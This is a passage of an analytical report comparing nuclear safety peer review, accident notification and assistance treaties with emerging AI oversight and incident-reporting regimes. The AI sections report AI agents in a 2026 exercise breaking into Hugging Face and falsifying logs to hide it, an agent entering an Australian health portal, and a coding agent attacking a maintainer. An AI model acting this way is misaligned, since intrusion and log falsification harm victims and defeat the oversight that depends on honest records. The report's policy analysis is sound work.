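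The visitors watch control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies. They also observe fire drills, refuelling and start-ups when possible. Between visits, INPO analyses the data that plants must send it and gives each American plant's managers a summary of the plant's performance twice a quarter. If a plant declines sharply, INPO staff spend more time there and help write a recovery plan.

INPO borrows many of its experts from the companies it reviews. About a third of its technical staff are utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and it expected about 650 more people to join short assignments in 2025. An engineer who reviews another company's plant one year may therefore host reviewers the next. This arrangement gives reviewers current knowledge of the work, but it may also make them lenient, which was Washington's worry about the Convention's reviews.

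### Why utilities listen to INPO

INPO gives each plant a score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chief executives must then attend a meeting on the results, where those with weak plants explain to their peers what went wrong and how they will fix it. Because the chief executive has to defend a poor score in front of the rest of the industry, a plant manager cannot hide it as they might hide a consultant's report.

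The score also affects what the utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which nuclear utilities own collectively, receives INPO's evaluations and checks them for problems that could affect a member's insurability. The other members share the cost of a large claim, so they have a direct interest in a strict review.

If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive can approach the utility's chief executive and then its board of directors. INPO can ultimately suspend the utility's membership.

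A utility that ignores its peers at INPO may soon have to deal with the NRC, a regulator with legal powers. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* provides for responses that range from meetings with managers to orders to shut a plant down. The NRC also publishes its own ratings. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that for 2025 the NRC placed five of the country's 95 reactors in the second of its five categories, which meant extra inspections. INPO's standards often exceed the law, but if INPO learns of an unreported breach of federal rules, it makes sure that the NRC finds out.

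INPO and the NRC try to stay independent of each other, because INPO does not want to become an arm of the government and the NRC has to form its own judgement. In 1990, two members of Congress asked for a review of this relationship. GAO (1991) records their view that INPO's evaluations could give the NRC useful information if it used them properly.

Utilities also have a reason to care about the safety of one another's plants. Washington notes that by 1997 utilities had cancelled or indefinitely postponed more than a hundred planned reactors, and the public's loss of confidence after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had hurt careful operators along with careless ones. The title of Rees's history of the industry after Three Mile Island, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this situation well.

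The drawback of this system is its secrecy. Members may not share INPO's reports with outsiders, and they try to keep the reports out of court cases, so people who live near a plant cannot find out its score. INPO argues that staff would stop talking frankly if outsiders could misuse the reports, which is plausible. But its board consists of its own chief executive and those of its member companies, and outsiders can do little to check whether it has been too lenient with a member.

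### Why WANO has less leverage

Reactor operators founded WANO in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. It has four regional centres, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta, whose members include companies from Canada, China, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. WANO's review method is much the same as INPO's in the United States, because the two organisations have jointly published the criteria their reviewers use.

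The pressures behind the method are harder to reproduce internationally than the method itself. No worldwide regulator can shut down a plant whose operator ignores WANO. The arrangement for sharing evaluations with NEIL covers only the INPO members that NEIL insures. Some operators belong to governments, which may care more about the electricity supply than about the opinion of foreign executives. Even at the Atlanta centre, plants outside the United States follow INPO's policy on dealing with poor performers voluntarily. TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima, was a WANO member before the meltdowns.

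The lessons of these reviews do not always reach new operators, who seem to have the most to learn from them. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has systematically collected the lessons of IAEA and WANO reviews at new reactors, and that the existing guidance is written for reviewers rather than plant managers. Peer pressure also works poorly on companies that have not yet joined the peer group. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says that INPO has had little contact with some companies designing new reactors, many of which make very small ones.

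### Do plants perform better after a visit?

World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports an IAEA analysis in which operators had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, more than 95% of OSART issues by the time of the follow-up. This shows that operators take the advice seriously, but not that their plants had fewer failures afterwards. The follow-up team normally includes some of the original reviewers, who are judging the response to their own recommendations, and work rated as "satisfactory progress" can be unfinished.

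INPO points out that unplanned shutdowns at American plants have become much rarer over its 45 years, and that the typical plant is now available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. But all US nuclear utilities belong to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities earn more when their reactors keep running. Rees credits self-regulation with a surprising success, but a history of one industry cannot separate the effect of self-regulation from these other causes.

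INPO reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. It also calls its goal of halving the number of consequential events from the 2021 level "challenging".

INPO's work on main generators comes closer to a test. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of generator failures that disrupted production doubled, and unplanned shutdowns from generator problems rose from an average of two a year to about five. INPO began special review visits in 2004 and suspended them once performance had improved. In 2016, after new reliability problems, it started monitoring generators again. The visits may well have helped, but INPO started them after an unusually bad period, and performance often improves after such periods without any intervention.

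A better study would compare plants that had just received a visit with similar plants still waiting for theirs, and count the failures at both over the following year. INPO has the data to do this, since plants report their failures to it and it schedules the visits. Its published chapter gives trends before and after its programmes but does not make this comparison. The case for on-site review therefore rests mainly on the quality of the process and the opinions of participants.

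### Outside reviewers at AI companies

AI developers began to let outsiders examine their systems more closely in 2025 and 2026. The arrangements differ in who chooses the reviewer, how much the reviewer can see and what happens after a bad result.

The nearest thing to a review by fellow AI operators took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic chose to run safety tests on each other's models. Each gave the other access to its models with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. The models were already on the market, so neither company could have stopped a release. Much of INPO's work is watching plant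 staff do their jobs, but neither company sent anyone to watch how the other's staff trained a model or responded to an alarm.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government institutes that examine AI models before release, by agreement with the developers. In 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes and versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests. The American institute had early access to an OpenAI agent and, after its release, found two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Like OSART teams, these reviewers can therefore get problems fixed without the power to compel changes. But neither institute can block a release, and the developer decides how much to show them.

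In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see things that a test of a finished model misses, such as staff dismissing alerts or a training run continuing after reaching a limit. The closest nuclear equivalent is the NRC's resident inspector, who works at a plant every day but is employed by the regulator. A company that invites its own evaluators can restrict what they see, as OpenAI did in November when it opened only parts of its work to outside assessors. It can also overrule them unless it has given up that right.

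The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for an external auditor. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an unfavourable audit would not oblige a company to stop anything. The audit could still embarrass the company's directors, particularly if the auditor reported to them directly, as INPO does when a utility's managers fail to respond.

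Illinois's annual audits helpfully follow a fixed timetable and come twice as often as INPO's visits, but developers can replace their models more than once a year. Who selects the auditor matters as much as the timetable. A company that hires its own auditor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one, but an American utility has no alternative to INPO, and its insurer reads INPO's reports.

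*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit models, information security and company governance once a model's training passed a set amount of computation. The institutes could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. No OSART, IRRS or WANO team can shut down a reactor, so the proposal is closer to NRC licensing than to peer review.

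As in the draft superintelligence treaty, the power to pause depends on tests that can identify a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a test can significantly change a model's results, and that nobody can foresee every dangerous ability. They quote the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot act as a "certification" that a system is safe.

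### Showing a valuable system to a rival

AI developers have strong reasons to keep reviewers out, especially those from competitors. A visitor who learned how a company had trained its latest model could help another company catch up. Governments have a similar concern, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software is useful to intelligence agencies as well as to banks.

Defenders of peer review can reply that nuclear operators faced this problem too and managed it. Since some American electricity markets opened to competition, utilities have kept sharing information on failures and sending staff to one another's plants. INPO made this easier by excluding commercial data on the power market from what members share. It also expects members not to use what they learn through INPO for competitive advantage. Chinese companies belong to WANO's Atlanta centre alongside every American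 nuclear utility, even though the two governments are rivals.

The problem was much milder in the nuclear industry, however. Most American utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they had little to gain commercially from learning one another's methods. A visitor to a plant can learn how the crew maintains a pump but cannot copy the reactor. With AI, a short description of a training method may be worth a great deal, and anyone who copies the file containing the model has the model. Even so, INPO reports that increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what it can share with WANO. If governments restrict safety advice about civilian power plants, they are likely to be stricter about advanced AI.

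Shared risk is also a weaker motive for AI companies. They have no common insurer like NEIL, and a developer might gain customers when a rival has an accident. The motive would be stronger if companies expected governments to respond to one serious accident by restricting all of them.

Using reviewers from government institutes or non-profit evaluators would remove part of the commercial problem, because these organizations have no competing product. But they may lack the recent practical experience that INPO gets by borrowing staff from utilities. AI researchers often change employers and take what they know with them, so a former employee of one developer could review another under a confidentiality agreement with little added risk of a leak.

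What the reviewer needs to see also matters. An outsider can test a model's behaviour without a copy of the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. To check whether a company follows a rule such as OpenAI's on pausing after serious alerts, a reviewer needs to see the logs and interview some staff, but doesn't need to know the training method. Companies in one country could start with such reviews, much as American utilities worked together through INPO for ten years before operators around the world founded WANO.

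## How states warn one another of an accident

A country downwind of a damaged reactor needs to know about the accident before it can keep people indoors, take cows off contaminated pasture and hand out iodine tablets, which work best when taken shortly before or soon after exposure.

### The 68 hours after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday, 26 April 1986. Officials in Moscow heard of the accident within hours, and a government commission reached the area that evening. By Sunday afternoon, when buses evacuated the nearly 50,000 inhabitants of Pripyat, the town next to the plant, the Soviet government had still not told any other country about the accident.

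On Monday morning, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 km away. Staff found radioactive particles on workers' shoes, suspected a leak at their own plant and sent most people home. But Forsmark's reactors were sound, and other Swedish stations were also detecting radiation. The mixture of radioactive elements pointed to a damaged reactor, and the wind had come from the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident, Soviet officials said they had no information.

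At 9 p.m. that day, a newsreader on Soviet television announced in a few sentences that one reactor at Chernobyl was damaged, people were receiving help, and the government had set up a commission. The announcement came about 68 hours after the explosion and 12 hours after the alarm at Forsmark. It did not give the time of the accident or the amount of radioactivity released. Poland, whose own monitoring stations had picked up the fallout, began giving iodine to children the next day without waiting for details from Moscow. Soviet scientists gave a full account only in late August, at an IAEA meeting in Vienna.

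No treaty had obliged the Soviet government to report the accident sooner. In January 1985 the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on which accidents a country should report to its neighbours and what it should tell them.

### When the duty to notify arises

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) replaced this voluntary arrangement with a duty to notify. It covers accidents at any reactor "wherever located", at fuel and waste facilities, during the transport or storage of nuclear fuel and waste, and in certain uses of radioactive material, such as medicine, industry and power for spacecraft. It also covers accidents involving private companies under a state's jurisdiction. The duty applies when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and the accident has caused or may cause a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance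 for another State".

The text attaches no dose or quantity to that phrase, so the government that had the accident, which has the most reason to keep quiet, must judge how serious the effects abroad might be. Neither the IAEA nor a neighbouring country can declare that the duty has arisen. But nobody has to prove harm, because the possibility of a significant release across a border is enough.

| Who acts | How fast | What they send | To whom |
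|---|---|---|---|
| State where the accident happened | "Forthwith" | Notice of the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location | The IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected |
| The same state | "Promptly" | The facility, the cause, the release, the weather, measurements, protective measures and the expected course | The same |
| The same state | "At appropriate intervals" | Updates, including the end of the emergency | The same |
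| IAEA | "Forthwith" | The notification it has received | Parties, IAEA members, other affected states and international organisations |

Neither "forthwith" nor "promptly" is defined in hours. But a government only has to send the data it has at the time, and it may give an assumed cause instead of an established one. It therefore has no good excuse for delaying the first message until investigators finish.

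Each party must name a contact point available at any hour, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date. In April 1986, Swedish diplomats had no such contact and had to find out for themselves whom to ask in Moscow.

Article 6 requires a state that is already providing information under the Convention to answer an affected country's questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. A government that never admits to an accident therefore has no duty under this article to answer. If a year of consultations fails to settle a dispute over the Convention, the dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, although a state can opt out of this procedure when it joins. This goes further than the dispute provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

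Nuclear weapons are not on the list of covered facilities and activities. Article 3 says that states "may" give notice of other nuclear accidents, and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have declared, without legal force, that they intend to do so for accidents with weapons. A reactor on a warship, however, seems to fall under the binding rule, because the rule covers reactors wherever they are located.

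The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. Every country with an operating nuclear power plant belongs, including Iran, which stayed out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. States evidently find it easier to promise to report an accident than to submit to the review that the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires every three years.

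### The severity scale

The public usually hears about an accident as a number on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
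| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | Minor problems with safety equipment |

The rating is based on harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of defence in depth. A near miss can therefore receive a fairly high rating. The fire at Vandellòs released no radioactivity but disabled several safety systems. At Forsmark in 2006, an electrical fault kept two of the four emergency generators from starting.

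INES ratings do not trigger the duty to notify. Three Mile Island is rated level 5 because the core was badly damaged, yet so little radioactivity escaped that no neighbouring country needed a warning. Each country also rates its own accidents, and Japan's rating of Fukushima lagged well behind events. Japan rated the accident level 4 on 12 March 2011, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April, a month after the meltdowns began. The French regulator had publicly rated it level 6 on 15 March. INES helps explain an accident afterwards, but a neighbouring country deciding whether to hand out iodine needs radiation measurements and a weather forecast.

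### Fukushima, a ruthenium cloud and a failed weapon test

Japan's government cooperated and easily met the first deadline, contacting the IAEA within hours of the earthquake on 11 March 2011, before the first explosion at the Fukushima plant. It struggled to provide later information, partly because it did not know the state of its own reactors. The IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, said publicly that he needed more detailed and timely information, and flew to Tokyo to ask for it. On 4 April the operator began releasing more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea. South Korea objected that it had not been properly warned, and Japan later accepted that it should have kept its neighbours better informed. The Convention deals with accidents, so it is unclear whether it covers a deliberate discharge made to cope with one.

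In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal found in used nuclear fuel. No government gave notice of an accident, and when the IAEA asked its members, none reported one that could explain the readings. IRSN, then the French institute for radiation protection, used weather data to trace the cloud to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. In November, Russia's weather service reported high readings near the Mayak reprocessing complex in the southern Urals, but the state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that there had been an accident there. In 2019 an international team led by IRSN's Olivier Masson analysed more than 1,300 measurements and named Mayak as the likely source.

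Even if the scientists are right, Russia may not have broken the Convention. The concentrations over the rest of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for another state. IRSN thought people within a few kilometres of the source might have needed protection, but they lived in the country that had the accident, and the Convention concerns effects on other countries.

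On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five Rosatom specialists. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation and then removed the announcement from its website. Rosatom said the test had involved an "isotope power source". American officials concluded that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

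Whether Russia had a duty to notify other states depends partly on which account of the explosion is true, and Russia held the evidence needed to decide the question. A missile driven by a reactor could fall under the Convention's phrase "any nuclear reactor wherever located". An isotope source in a weapon is on none of the Convention's lists, so notice would be voluntary. The duty would also require a possible release of significance to another country. Norway measured only traces of radioactive iodine, which its experts could not link to the explosion.

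### What it costs to say nothing

Neighbouring countries can also detect an accident through their own measurements. European countries share radiation readings from thousands of stations, and the organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty plans a worldwide network of 80 stations that analyse radioactive particles in the air. The elements in a sample indicate what kind of facility released them, and weather models show where the air has been. A government that hides a large release can therefore expect its neighbours to discover the accident, its approximate location and the attempt to hide it.

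A state can also attract attention by switching off its monitoring instruments. Two days after the explosion at Nyonoksa, two Russian stations in the test-ban network stopped sending data, and two more stopped a few days later. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary. News outlets reported the gap, which probably drew more attention to the accident than a few unremarkable readings would have.

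How much the risk of detection deters a government from hiding an accident depends on the size of the release. The fallout from Chernobyl was so heavy that the Soviet Union stopped denying the accident less than a day after Sweden detected it. Russia denied the ruthenium release for years and lost little except credibility. Monitoring is also slower than a direct warning, because it detects radioactive material only after it has arrived, while a government can phone its neighbours before the wind carries the material to them.

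### What AI developers have to report

A similar warning about an AI system would have to start with its developer, just as a nuclear warning starts with the plant. The EU, California and New York have each passed laws requiring developers to report incidents.

| Rules | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |
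| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office or, in the urgent case, a suitable authority |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state |

These deadlines are more precise than "forthwith", but the events that trigger them are often defined much more narrowly than in the nuclear convention. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that the EU and Californian definitions mostly require harm to have happened already. In California, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, counts only once it has led to harm such as injury. A developer may detect the theft at once and never learn what the thief did with the weights. Gomez and colleagues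 found only one trigger in the two laws that doesn't require confirmed harm: California's rule on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. The EU's code of practice goes further than the Act by listing stolen weights among the cybersecurity breaches to report.

None of these rules requires the authority that receives a report to warn governments outside its jurisdiction. Nuclear law requires operators to report accidents to regulators and states to warn one another, but AI law has only parts of the first requirement.

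### A test for when to warn other countries

Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for the missing link, based on the rules in force in April 2026 and on practice in fields such as public health and finance. It puts eight questions to an incident, roughly in this order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident are the assessors?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, it goes to other countries immediately.
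4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

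The answers lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that other countries need do nothing. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the third question is asked before harm is proven because there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from cause to damage. Similarly, World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

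The researchers then walked ten cases through the questions.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Claude Code; mass sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a cluster of Russian influence campaigns; a Russian-linked effort to plant disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
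| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The procedure handled sudden, severe events well but had more trouble with harm that builds up slowly. Grok users produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. The paper is a little inconsistent in attributing escalation to the combined severity of the deepfakes and of the psychological harm, while also reporting that neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm.

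Only one of the ten cases concerned loss of control. In that case, a coding agent researched and publicly criticised a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, and nobody identified the agent's operator or underlying model. An alert seems about right. But one mild case is little evidence of how the procedure would handle a serious one, and the researchers were judging their own design without an independent list of correct answers. The exercise is therefore better evidence of where such rules are hard to apply than of how often they would give the right result.

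Gomez and colleagues deliberately left intent out of the eight questions because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours and do not need it to decide whether other countries should know. This suits AI well, because a runaway agent breaking into a hospital's computers looks the same from the outside as a criminal doing it. A rule that covered only accidents could not be applied until investigators had established intent.

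### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war. They wanted to prevent either side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

The United States and China have been working intermittently towards something similar for AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the two governments first discussed an emergency channel in California in 2023. Talks in Switzerland the next year went badly because the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and wanted to discuss American export controls. Interest in the channel revived in May 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model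 alarmed both governments.

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a further round of talks in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". The quoted passages do not define an incident or specify how quickly a government must report one or who would receive the report.

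Chinese officials were aware of these gaps. On 2 October 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks were meant to cover a shared definition of major risk, the kinds of incident to report, the deadline for reporting, the information to share and the consequences of failing to report. The last item goes beyond the nuclear convention, which has no penalty for failing to report.

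Reports of what followed give little detail and differ on whether the channel already existed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, spoke about it on 10 November. *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, reported that the mechanism for alerting each other was already in place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported him as saying that the two countries were still establishing it.

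Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main AI result Bessent described afterwards was an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even this understanding did not appear in any written statement. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November.

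Analysts disagree about which incidents the channel should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more calls, including some about trivial events, but the warning would come before anyone was hurt. Triolo also notes that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents to them.

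### Two break-ins against the clock

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, warnings about AI came far later than the nuclear timetable would require. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. In the other incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew by August, but the incident was not reported until 10 September.

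| | From the event until the operator knew | From the event until disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | At once | 68 hours, after Sweden had detected the fallout |
| Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days | 3 to 5 days, by the victim |
| Medicare portal | At least 44 days | 84 days |

If a convention like the nuclear one had applied to AI, the United States would have had to give notice, because OpenAI is a company under its jurisdiction. In the Hugging Face case, the United States could not have named the source before 20 July, and then only if OpenAI had told the government at once. Hugging Face has users worldwide, so many countries had reason to want the warning. Like Sweden after Chernobyl, Hugging Face could announce that something had happened but not where it came from.

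The nuclear rule that allows a notice to give an assumed cause would have helped a little. OpenAI was running agents with hacking skills in an exercise when a well-known AI platform reported an intrusion. On 16 July, OpenAI could have told the authorities that it was checking whether its own systems were responsible. An early message like this can turn out to be wrong, and a company with shareholders and lawyers will not send one unless the law requires it.

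The Medicare case is worse, although much of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and a duty to notify could not have shortened that part. Even if OpenAI found out only on 31 August, another ten days passed, about three and a half times as long as the Soviet silence after Chernobyl. The comparison is harsh, since a breach of a data portal is far less serious than a burning reactor. The Medicare case is also the clearer of the two in law, because an American company's system had entered a foreign government's computers.

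Existing law probably would not have triggered a reporting deadline. Neither incident is known to have injured anyone, which rules out most of California's triggers. The falsified logs at Hugging Face might fall under the rule on deceiving a developer, but that rule exempts behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI could argue that its exercise was such a test. The EU's code would have required a report of a serious cybersecurity breach by 25 July for Hugging Face, and within five days of OpenAI's discovery for the Australian portal. Under the eight-question procedure, the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reported to other governments immediately as a developer's loss of control.

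Australia is an ally of the United States, but if the agent had entered a Chinese health database, officials in Beijing might have found the traces weeks before anyone at OpenAI did and taken them for American espionage. Christopher LaRoche writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

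A phone call alone might not reassure anyone. A government caught spying could blame a runaway AI system, and the other side would have no equivalent of an air sample to check that claim. The caller would need to share evidence such as the agent's logs, which may also reveal how the developer's systems work. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

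An AI developer risks less by staying silent about an accident than a nuclear operator does, because an AI system gives off nothing that a station in another country can measure. The victim may notice an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, but the developer usually holds the record that links it to a particular model. Gomez and colleagues call this a detection asymmetry, because the company that can see the danger has the least incentive to report it, and they conclude that reporting should be compulsory. Requiring victims to report intrusions by AI agents would add a second source of information, but only about the intrusions they notice.

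### Does a treaty need a disaster first?

Some people who want binding international rules for AI expect governments to agree on them only after a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to make the danger obvious. Chernobyl is their best example. Government experts met in Vienna for about four weeks in July and August 1986 to work on two conventions, one on notifying other states of an accident and one on requests for help. States adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. Three Mile Island had led to no treaty seven years earlier because little radioactivity escaped and other governments saw it as an American problem.

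But much of the work was already done when Chernobyl happened, and the experts could draw on the IAEA's 1985 guidelines. Both superpowers were members of the agency, which had the staff to prepare a conference. The source of the fallout was not in doubt, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who needed to repair his government's reputation, called for an international warning system in a television address on 14 May.

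Other cases fit the warning-shot theory less well. COVID-19 killed millions, yet states needed more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, and the United States stayed out. States adopted the first treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident before the American–Soviet agreement of 1971, although two American bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed abroad in the 1960s and scattered plutonium. A disaster can clearly speed up an agreement, but these examples suggest that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

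By late November 2026, the summer's AI incidents had produced no treaty comparable to the one of 1986. The comparison is slightly unfair, because that treaty came five months after Chernobyl, and five months from the Hugging Face attack would run until mid-December. Still, there was little sign of a treaty. The damage was small next to Chernobyl's, and no international body had a draft ready. VOA reports that Donald Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

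The channel with China comes closest to a result, and its origins also count against the theory. The Los Angeles Times described officials exploring it in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, because of a new model's capabilities rather than anything it had done. The incidents may have made agreement easier in September, but they did not start the talks.

Governments that expect a warning shot could write an equivalent of the 1985 guidelines before it happens. This short text would set out what counts as an incident, who calls whom and what the first message must contain. The United States and China need to settle most of this for their own channel anyway, and other countries could adopt the result without waiting for a treaty.

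## How states help one another before and after an accident

A country dealing with a nuclear accident may need specialists, instruments or hospital beds that it does not have. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency* (1986), the companion to the treaty on early warning, sets out how a country asks for help and which terms apply if another country agrees to help.

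### What the parties promise

Any party that needs help may ask any other party or the IAEA, even if the accident happened abroad. The requesting party must specify the help it needs or, if it can't, work this out with the helper. The Convention requires a party that receives a request to decide promptly and reply whether it can help, and on what terms, but doesn't require it to help. Parties must also tell the IAEA in advance, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts, equipment and materials they could make available.

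Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the country that asked for help directs the work on its own territory. A foreign team therefore cannot take over a damaged plant, even if it thinks the local managers are making mistakes. The team's leader keeps immediate charge of its people and equipment. At any time, either side can consult the other and then ask in writing to end the assistance.

The Convention also settles who bears the costs and the legal risks.

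| Question | Default rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the help? | The requesting state, if the helper charges | The helper can offer help free, or waive or postpone payment |
| Can the requesting state arrest or sue the helpers, or seize their equipment? | No, for acts in the performance of their duties; their equipment is immune from seizure | A state can opt out when it joins |
| Who answers claims if the helpers cause damage there? | The requesting state | Wilful misconduct; a state can also opt out entirely or for gross negligence |
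| Who compensates helpers for deaths, injuries and lost equipment? | The requesting state | The same |

These defaults favour the helper, which makes sense if governments are to send people into a contaminated building at short notice. But they can be hard on a victim. A country that suffers fallout from a neighbour's reactor has to pay for the help it requests unless the helpers waive the bill. The helping governments decide whether to charge, though they must consider where the accident originated and the needs of developing countries and countries without nuclear facilities.

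### How the IAEA matches requests with offers

The IAEA created an emergency response network in 2000 and later redesigned it because the original rules discouraged countries from joining. Under the current manual, the IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network* (2018), usually called RANET, governments register teams, laboratories and hospitals that they could lend. Registration does not oblige them to send anything. A request goes through these steps:

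1. The government sends the IAEA a description of the emergency and chooses from eight kinds of help, such as searching for radioactive sources, decontamination or medical support.
2. An IAEA assistance officer looks for suitable registered resources. If it is unclear what the country needs, a small team may go there first to find out.
3. The officer alerts the governments that have those resources, and they reply with offers.
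4. The IAEA, the requesting government and the helpers sign an action plan, which covers technical, financial, diplomatic and practical matters.
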